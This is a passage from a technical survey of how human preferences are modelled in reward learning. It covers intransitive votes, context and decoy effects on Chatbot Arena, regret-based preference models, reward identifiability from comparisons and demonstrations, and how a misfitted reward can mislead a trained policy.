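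A circle can fail Xing's condition even when the majorities are consistent. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples of Arena models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third by majority vote. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of triples. The other 23% are not all cycles, because a Bradley-Terry fit can rank two models against the majority even without one.

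In 1969, Amos Tversky produced cyclic preferences in individual people using a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. People chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked nearly equal, but chose the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series. *Decision Forest* (2019) presents this as a well-known case that random errors around a fixed utility cannot explain. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such cycles exist but not how common they are. Labellers might show similar cycles when comparing a series of responses, each slightly more detailed and slightly less accurate than the last.

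Data cleaning can hide cycles. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels that form cycles or gives them less weight, so a count of cycles in the cleaned data would be too low.

AI judges also contradict themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. Part of the cause may be that judges favor an answer because it is shown first or second, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this bias and non-transitivity occur together. These rates matter for reward models trained on AI labels, but they are not evidence about people.

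### Telling one person's cycles from a crowd's

As the Condorcet paradox shows, pooled votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. One person's repeated votes can also form a cycle, because she may care more about accuracy on one day and style on another. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which every choice follows some consistent ranking, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to a language model's repeated choices and finds that several rankings predict them better than one.

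Mixing rankings can produce only weak cycles. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three vote shares can't add up to more than 2. In a cycle where each result is 20–10, the shares add up to exactly 2. If each result were 24–6, they would add up to 2.4, which no mix of rankings could produce. The limit is the same whether the votes come from one person or many.

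Careless mistakes can also produce cycles. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking but picks the wrong option with probability e on every pair. Her votes on the three pairs among three options form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). If she answers the same question twice, her answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), twice the probability of a cycle. So if people change 10% of their answers when asked again, mistakes alone will produce cycles in 5% of triples. A much higher rate would suggest that some people have cyclic preferences. Large RLHF datasets rarely include the repeated questions needed for this test.

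### Near-copies and decoys

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose 60 people split 30–30 between a recording of a symphony and one of a concerto. If a second recording of the concerto is added, the axiom implies 20 votes for each of the three. But the concerto lovers would probably divide their votes between its two recordings, giving 30, 15 and 15. The odds of the symphony over the first concerto recording would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's taste had changed.

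Adding an option can also change the odds between two others, even if nobody chooses it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the design used by Huber and co-authors (1982), who added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of two options but not clearly worse than the other. Such a decoy tends to draw people towards the option that is clearly better than it. In Dan Ariely's example, 32 of 100 students chose a print-and-online magazine subscription over a cheaper online-only one. When the list also included a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one, 84 chose the combined subscription and nobody chose print-only. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) also describes a compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes a middle one more attractive.

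These effects could distort rewards fitted to rankings, or to choices among several responses. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) offers a way to check for them. It extends the usual choice model so that each option can raise or lower the appeal of the others, and estimates these effects from recorded choices.

#### Similar models on Chatbot Arena

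The similarity of two options affects the choice between them even when there is no third option. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Nearly identical models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ. The better model should therefore win more often than their scores predict.

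The researchers multiplied the score gap by a factor that depends on how the two models are related. A factor of 1, their baseline for unrelated models, gives the Bradley-Terry prediction. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

| Relation between the models | Factor, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Factor, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
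| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, not counting ties. Their results against other models implied that the larger one would win 60.3%. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, and the evidence that any one factor differs from 1 is weak, but taken together the three clearly do (p = 0.004).

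The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are counted. Voters declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and in 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the factor for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

The practical error is modest. On votes not used in the fit, the ordinary scores predicted odds between related models that were about 9% too close to even. A correction roughly halved this error and barely changed the leaderboard order.

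Arena scores each model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that the Arena pattern extends to reward models. This is plausible because engineers often ask labellers to compare two responses from the same policy, and such responses are usually very similar. But differences in taste among voters could also produce the Arena pattern, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

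The researchers also asked AI judges to choose among three answers. With all prompts pooled, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied, as Debreu's example predicts. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

### Mistakes on easy comparisons

If the noise in people's choices is logistic, they should rarely choose the much worse of two responses. Suppose seven responses form a chain in which each one beats the next 75% of the time. The odds of the first beating the last should be 3⁶, or 729 to 1, so about one person in 730 should choose the last. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about one in 20 should choose it.

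*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a table of comparisons fits the model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a similar test for models with other noise shapes. Both tests need tables that RLHF projects seldom collect.

People change their answers often enough to suggest that mistakes are common even on easy pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When they had first called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

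That leaves 34 matches in the other 46 cases (74%), which presumably began as "much better" judgments. If each person had a fixed probability of choosing each answer, a 74% match rate implies that people picked the less favoured one about 15% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.7. The sample is tiny, and some people may have changed their minds. Logistic noise could also produce this result if the gap really is 1.7, so refuting it would take a separate measure of how much the answers differ in quality.

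Xing explains how voters could still make frequent mistakes when the gap in quality between two responses is large. Two responses may get similar numbers of votes because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing's model multiplies the true gap by the attention a voter gives that comparison and adds a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. In one of Xing's examples, uneven attention makes the Bradley-Terry fit rank a worse response above a better one, even though most voters preferred the better one.

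Attention also seems to differ between people. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, some people's choices were six times as sensitive to a difference as others'. Response times contained information about the size of the difference that single votes did not. Limited attention alone would make near-copies harder to tell apart, but Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between them were more decisive than expected.

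A deeper problem than noise is that people may sometimes have no underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. The researchers studied two datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. They measured consistency on similar prompts rather than identical ones, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be reasonable. They also accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

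### Reward collected or regret

Christiano and colleagues put each clip's total reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. With totals R₁ and R₂, this gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from state s. When actions have predictable results,

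regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

and

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. It collects −2 and ends where V = −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it takes two steps away from the goal. It again collects −2 but ends where V = −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The total-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

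The total-reward and regret models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The total-reward model predicts a preference for the first clip, because that car has lost no reward yet. The regret model predicts a preference for the second, because that car did the best it could.

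If luck affects the result, the full version of regret compares each action's expected outcome with the best expected outcome. Someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins still has regret, because not buying it had a better expected outcome.

#### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks worth $1. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

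They gave both models the game's true rewards, fitted only a scaling factor, and tested the predictions on preferences held back from the fit.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better, but both models left most of the loss unexplained. Without repeated answers to the same question, nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss is noise. In two groups of pairs with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start (rank correlation of at least 0.3).

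This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward inside a clip, at least in a simple game whose rewards they have learned. It is weaker evidence for the exact regret formula, which assumes that people can recognise the best available move. The researchers deliberately made the best move hard to recognise in the delivery game.

The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation, a clarifying question may be worth little by itself but improve the responses that follow, so the two models could disagree.

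### Keeping only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a fitted reward function only needs to put responses in the right order. For example, an engineer who generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep the same one if every reward doubles.

They therefore replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier. Responses that won their comparisons become positive examples, and those that lost become negative examples. The classifier learns to predict whether a response won, using only that response's features and not its opponent's. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

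In the earlier worked example, A won 44 of its 60 votes, B won 30 and C won 16. A classifier would give them rewards of ln(44/16) ≈ 1.01, 0 and −1.01, which ranks them in the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit. But because the classifier ignores opponents, it can overrate a response that faced only weak ones.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They generated 500 responses per prompt, kept the one that each fitted reward ranked highest, and scored it with an existing reward model in place of human judgment. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

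The stand-in reward model also produced the labels, with simulated mistakes. In the experiments that varied the error rate, those mistakes followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model was correct by design. The results therefore show how well each method learns from noisy labels, but not which method works better when people's choices depart from the model.

The order of the rewards also doesn't determine the size of the gaps between them, and a policy trained with a penalty depends on those gaps. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and the penalty weight is 1, the trained policy writes A 57% of the time with the Bradley-Terry rewards from the worked example and 67% of the time with the classifier's rewards.

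The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter when actions are risky. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. People would rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better.

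### What repeated votes would settle

The Bradley-Terry model's assumptions of exact transitivity, independence from other options and equal noise each fail in some human data. The best-measured failure changes win rates by only a few percentage points, and it concerns comparisons between whole models rather than single responses. The model's assumption about noise when two options differ greatly in reward is the least tested, although the size of the fitted rewards depends on it.

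Researchers could learn much more by asking the same people twice. Suppose 200 people judged every pair among seven responses to one prompt, then judged them again a week later with the left and right positions swapped. Each person would answer 42 questions, about as many as in the delivery study. Researchers could use the share of answers each person changed to measure that person's noise and estimate how many cycles mistakes alone would cause. More cycles than that in individuals' answers would be evidence against transitivity, while cycles only in the pooled votes would suggest that people have different preferences.

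If the seven responses formed the chain described earlier, the 400 votes comparing its two ends would also test whether some answers are random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worst response would get fewer than one vote on average. If 10% of answers were random, it would get about 20. Detecting a small effect, such as the difference between the two Llama models (60.3% against 64.7%), would take more votes, nearly 1,000 on a single pair.

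Repeated votes can't reveal a flaw that people always miss. To measure what people miss, researchers would have to plant errors of known seriousness in good responses and count how often people still choose those responses.

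## Whether comparisons and demonstrations reveal the same reward

According to the hidden-utility view, the same reward function explains how a person votes and how she acts. A reward fitted to people's votes on summaries should then match one fitted to the summaries they write. Even two correct fits can differ, though, because each kind of data leaves parts of the reward undetermined. People may also vote or act differently than the fitted models assume, and then the two fits can rank the same summaries in opposite orders.

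### What optimal demonstrations leave open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. The observer knows where each action leads and assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. To simplify the notation, label the actions so that she always takes action 1. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they proved that her policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

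(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the demonstrator will collect from there. The condition therefore requires her action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

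Suppose a person who can steer a robot to a hallway or a charging dock always chooses the dock. The condition then requires only that the dock's reward be at least as high as the hallway's. Rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the hallway fit, but so do 100 and 0, or −4 and −5. Zero for both also fits, as it did for the cyclist's routes.

Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and suggest ways to choose among the solutions. One is to limit the size of the rewards and pick the reward function under which the demonstrated actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin. If the engineer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, this rule gives the dock 1 and the hallway −1, and the sizes of these rewards come from that limit.

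### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Some changes to a reward can never affect which policy is best. In 1999 Ng and co-authors introduced one family of them, called potential shaping. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, with zero for states that end the task. A step from s to s′ then earns

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potentials cancel over a complete trajectory, except for the starting state's potential. Every trajectory from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount of reward.

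The robot from the earlier regret example loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. If there is no discounting and Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a step towards the goal now earns 0 and a step away earns −2.

| Behaviour | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal, 5 steps | −5 | 0 |
| Route with one wrong step, 7 steps | −7 | −2 |
| Clip of two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 |
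| Clip of two steps away from the goal | −2 | −4 |

The complete routes differ by 2 points under either reward, so neither demonstrations nor votes on complete routes can distinguish the two rewards. Votes on clips can distinguish them if people judge clips by total reward, because the two clips tie under the original reward but not under the shaped one.

Each clip's shaped total is also its negative regret. So if people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, an engineer who fits total rewards to their votes will recover the shaped reward rather than the original one. A robot trained on either reward would take the direct route.

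### Exact results for both kinds of data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what comparisons and demonstrations would each leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. In the table, a noisy person chooses according to the exponential formula with a known noise level, and an error-free person always picks the trajectory or clip with the higher total reward. A step is a move from one state to another by a particular action.

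| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping, and redistribution among the possible results of an action |
| Noisy votes on complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and any change to steps that nobody can reach |
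| Noisy votes on clips of any length | Any change to impossible steps |
| Error-free votes on complete trajectories | At least the changes for noisy votes on complete trajectories, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Error-free votes on clips of any length | At least multiplying by a positive number and changing impossible steps; apart from impossible steps, at most changes that keep the order of the step rewards and leave zero at zero |

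The first two rows assume that the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. Recorded trajectories contain less information, especially when the demonstrator is optimal, because she may never visit many of the states she could reach.

Noisy votes on clips determine the most about the reward because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between any two clips, including an empty one. An empty clip has a total reward of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's exact reward. Real projects don't ask people to make such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so they could add the same constant to every step's reward without affecting the comparisons.

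Redistribution matters when an action has more than one possible result. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two results have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so a demonstrator takes the action equally often under both. A person who compares trajectories can see which state the robot reached, so her votes can distinguish the two rewards. If engineers later use the robot where the first result happens 90% of the time, the action is worth 9 under one reward and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, a redistribution undetectable from the original data can give that action any average reward.

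Text generation avoids this problem because adding a token never has a random result. People also compare responses to the same prompt, so the potential can take a different value for each prompt. Noisy demonstrations and noisy votes on complete responses therefore both determine the reward only up to potential shaping. Shaping moves reward between the tokens of a response and changes the response's total reward only by a constant that depends on the prompt. With unlimited data and the right noise model, both kinds of data would thus give the same reward gaps between responses to the same prompt.

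However, the engineer has to know the noise level, because the fitted reward gaps are measured in units of the noise. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their results for noisy votes depend heavily on the form of the noise, and that real demonstrators are rarely optimal or noisy in exactly the way assumed.

Combining two data sources provably reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each one determines something that the other leaves open. But in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined. For example, adding demonstrations to unlimited noisy votes on complete trajectories would reveal nothing more about the reward. The practical reasons for combining comparisons and demonstrations are that real datasets are small and that the two kinds of data contain different errors.

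### Opposite rankings from one population

In the population described earlier, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A. If each of 100 people writes their favorite response, 60 write A and 40 write B. A reward fitted to these demonstrations puts A above B by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If the same people vote on every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A by about 0.31, because B wins every vote against C.

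Each person in this population wrote and voted consistently with her own ranking, but the assumption that everyone shares one reward function failed. The pooled choices also violate Luce's Choice Axiom. A beats C 60–40 when people see only those two. When B is also available, A still gets 60 choices but C gets none, because the 40 people who prefer C to A now choose B.

The same reversal can occur when every individual satisfies the axiom. Suppose each person in the larger group chooses by the Plackett-Luce formula, with strengths of 16 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Each person in the smaller group uses the same formula, with strengths of 16 for B, 4 for C and 1 for A.

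| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, out of 100 | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| Reward fitted to demonstrations | 1.51 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Reward fitted to comparisons | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0 |

The demonstrations favour A because it is the larger group's first choice, while the comparisons favour B because almost everyone puts it first or second. B also has a higher average reward, by 0.28, but the earlier examples show that comparisons don't always agree with the average.

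If engineers recorded who wrote each demonstration and who voted on each comparison, they could tell when the two pooled rewards conflict only because they combine data from different people. In that case, the reward inferred from each person's demonstrations would agree with the reward inferred from that person's votes.

### Preferences and irrationality

Every method so far assumes a rule that connects what people want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't justify that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

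Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy from that reward. Suppose a cyclist always avoids the hill. She may dislike hills and plan well, love hills and reliably pick the route she will enjoy least, or follow a fixed habit unrelated to what she wants. Watching her in more cities doesn't help, because each explanation can also fit her behaviour there.

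An AI system that acts on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could lose a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and co-authors, which compares policies by their loss, meaning the reward they forgo. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually handle this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such pair is enough to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to that limit, such as one that gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and has her maximise it. They argue that a realistic account of her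 goals and biases takes a longer program. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite of her true reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little code. These results are partly informal because they depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation can't supply, about what counts as a person's reward and what counts as her mistake. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

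#### Whether the argument applies to votes

A vote is also behaviour, so in principle the argument applies to comparisons too. The Bradley-Terry rewards in the worked example were ln 4, ln 2 and 0. Rewards of −ln 4, −ln 2 and 0 would predict the same votes if people tended to choose the worse response. The counts cannot rule this out, and every reward model is built on the assumption that people tend to choose the better response.

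The assumption is much easier to accept for votes, though, because a vote depends less on skill than a demonstration does. If a beginner at chess loses her queen, an observer who assumes she plays well will infer that she wanted to lose it. If the observer instead shows her two finished games and asks which result she prefers, her lack of skill hardly matters.

This advantage shrinks when the options are hard to judge. If labellers prefer the longer of two legal memos, they may value the detail, or they may be mistaking length for quality. Both explanations would produce the same votes, so someone has to decide which one to build into the model.

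#### A demonstrator who is still learning

An observer who assumes less about a person's rationality can conclude less about her reward. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who doesn't yet know what is best for her, such as a viewer who tries many genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers. First they assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn the sizes of the rewards, because someone who settles quickly on thrillers might find comedies almost as good or might find them unbearable.

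They then assume that the viewer chooses by the exponential formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. Under this assumption, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards, up to an added constant, from how often the viewer chooses each option. These are mathematical results, and several related guarantees remain conjectures.

### A separate noise level for each kind of data

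People may have the same reward in two tasks but choose much more noisily in one of them. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 unit of reward. If people vote with a rationality level β of 2, 88% of them will vote for the better response. If they write with a β of only 0.5, they will produce the better response 62% of the time they write one of the two. An engineer who assumes a β of 1 for both tasks will infer a reward gap of 2 from the votes and 0.5 from the writing.

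Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. They simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared trajectories or stopped a robot as it moved across a grid of coloured squares. To estimate β, they gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five responses under each function. They then inferred an unknown reward from five new responses.

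When people were very noisy, estimating β led to much better rewards than fixing it at 1, and did about as well as using the true value. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks an option that is worse by 2 units. Under the true reward, that choice has a probability of 12% if β is 1 but 0.005% if β is 5, so at the higher β a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best fits whatever β the engineer assumes.

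Ghosal and colleagues also found that which kind of data is more informative depends on the noise. Even with the same β for both kinds, comparisons were more informative when β was low and demonstrations when it was high. This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues' calibration step assumes that people pursue their own goals as well, or as badly, as they pursue a goal that a researcher assigns them. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Ghosal and colleagues chose the step for its simplicity and accept that it may not be practical.

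### Demonstrations and comparisons together

#### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues to nine games. They first trained a policy to imitate human players, then fitted a reward model to comparisons of clips from the policy's play and continued training the policy on that reward. The largest setting used 6,800 comparisons, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A program that knew the game's score answered most of the comparisons, and human contractors answered them in some runs.

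In six of the nine games, combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone at every amount of feedback. In two games, the combined method outperformed the human demonstrator. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. A single demonstrated episode often made a clear difference.

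Ibarz and colleagues explain the benefit of demonstrations mainly through exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that explores at random produces clips that look much alike, so a person comparing them can't convey much. Imitating demonstrations takes the policy to places where its behaviour is worth comparing. On this account, demonstrations improve the comparison data and need not contain different information about what people want.

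Demonstrations made results worse in Enduro, where the human expert had played relatively badly. In Private Eye, comparisons made the imitating policy much worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as labels, by pairing clips from the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and always recording the demonstration as preferred.

#### Doing better than the demonstrator

A method that matches a demonstrator's behaviour also copies her limits. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* with T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a Bradley-Terry model in which the higher-ranked of two demonstrations should have the higher total reward. Any two demonstrations of different rank rule out the all-zero reward, which no set of unranked demonstrations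 can do.

Suppose a robot covers 1, 2 and 3 metres in three demonstrations. A method that matches the average distance will train a robot to cover 2 metres. If people instead rank longer distances higher, the fitted reward will probably increase with distance, so a robot trained on it may cover 10 metres.

To test T-REX on three simulated robots, the researchers took sets of 9 to 40 poor demonstrations from early in a policy's training and ranked them by true reward. They cut each demonstration into pieces of 50 steps and trained five networks on 5,000 random pairs of pieces. Each piece was given the rank of its full demonstration, so some labels were wrong. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, the trained policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked when the rankings were noisy, and when demonstrations were ranked only by the order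 in which an improving learner had produced them.

T-REX relies on extrapolation, which can go wrong. If people rank a 200-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 50-word answer third, the fitted reward may favour a 2,000-word answer. The method is closer to learning from comparisons than to ordinary IRL, because it doesn't assume that any demonstration is good and learns the reward only from the ranking.

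#### One loss for every kind of feedback

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine votes, good demonstrations and deliberately bad ones in a method called LEOPARD. It treats all of them as partial rankings. Good demonstrations rank above the policy's behaviour, and bad ones rank below it. For each trajectory i in a ranking, the fit tries to raise

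exp(βR_i) / [exp(βR_i) + Σ exp(βR_k)],

where the sum covers the trajectories ranked below i, and β can differ between kinds of feedback. Only recorded trajectories enter the sum, so the method doesn't need to list everything a demonstrator could have done. If the total loss falls below ln 2, the reward agrees with every ranking, because a single disagreement would cost at least that much.

Each test used 16 random seeds. With limited feedback, LEOPARD did significantly better than the usual approach of running IRL on the demonstrations and then training on comparisons. Using several kinds of feedback was often better than using only one.

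LEOPARD assumes that good demonstrations rank above both the policy's current and future behaviour. This conflicts with the aim of surpassing the demonstrator, because those rankings are wrong if the policy becomes better than the demonstrator. A related problem appeared in the Cliffwalking task, where the policy could behave as badly as the bad demonstrations, so the researchers had to change the rankings for that task.

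#### Where the feedback came from

| Experiment | Source of the demonstrations | Source of the comparisons or rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Human players | Mostly a program that knew the score |
| T-REX, robot tasks | Partly trained policies | True reward |
| LEOPARD | Policies trained on the true reward | True reward, with logistic noise in the votes |

In all three studies, most of the comparisons came from a known reward, and in the last two the demonstrators had also trained on that reward. The experiments therefore show that combining comparisons with demonstrations helps when both come from the same reward, but they can't show whether this is true of real people's comparisons and demonstrations.

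### Writing and judging text

In principle, language models are well suited to testing whether comparisons and demonstrations reveal the same reward, because the reward is the only unknown in the decision process that Sun and van der Schaar describe. Developers also routinely collect both example answers and votes. But they usually train the model to imitate the examples instead of fitting a reward to them, so they have no second reward to compare with the one from the votes.

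The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues studied give some indirect evidence. The reference summaries were demonstrations, written by the people who wrote the posts. Labellers usually preferred the trained policy's summaries, so the references were not the best by the labellers' standards. The writers may have wanted different things from a summary than the labellers did, or they may have wanted the same things but written quickly. Because the labellers didn't write the references themselves, we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

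## Whether a wrong preference model harms the trained policy

An error in the fitted reward harms the policy only if it changes the policy's outputs. Overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount does no harm, but giving a bad answer the highest reward can ruin the policy, because training pushes it toward the highest-scoring answers.

| Source of error | Example | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind |
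|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Ten people split 4–6 on a pair that the whole population would split 60–40 | The error shrinks towards zero |
| Comparisons that miss outputs the policy later writes | Labellers compare only short answers, but the policy learns to write long ones | The error can remain, because the new votes are also about short answers |
| A wrong model of choice | In the earlier 60/40 population, the fit ranks B above A although most people prefer A | The error remains, because the fit already uses the true vote shares |

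### One unlucky vote

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and the only problem is missing comparisons. A policy that maximises the fitted reward still falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many votes engineers collect.

Their example has four responses that differ in two features. To make it concrete, suppose that an invented citation lowers a response's true reward by 1 and a closing summary raises it by 0.1. All but one of the votes are between two responses that both contain an invented citation, but only one response has a summary. We can learn from these votes how much a summary is worth, but nothing about the effect of an invented citation.

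The remaining vote compares an answer that has only the invented citation with a plain answer. The plain answer is better by 1, so the voter has a 27% chance of choosing the wrong one. If she does, the fit gives invented citations the largest reward that the proof's limit on the weights allows, which is about 1.36.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky vote |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation and summary | −0.9 | 1.46 |
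| Invented citation only | −1 | 1.36 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Summary only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The policy then writes the answer with both features, which is 1 worse than the best answer. With many votes on summaries, this happens about 27% of the time, so the average shortfall is about 0.27. The bound of 0.1 is lower because it must also hold for small datasets.

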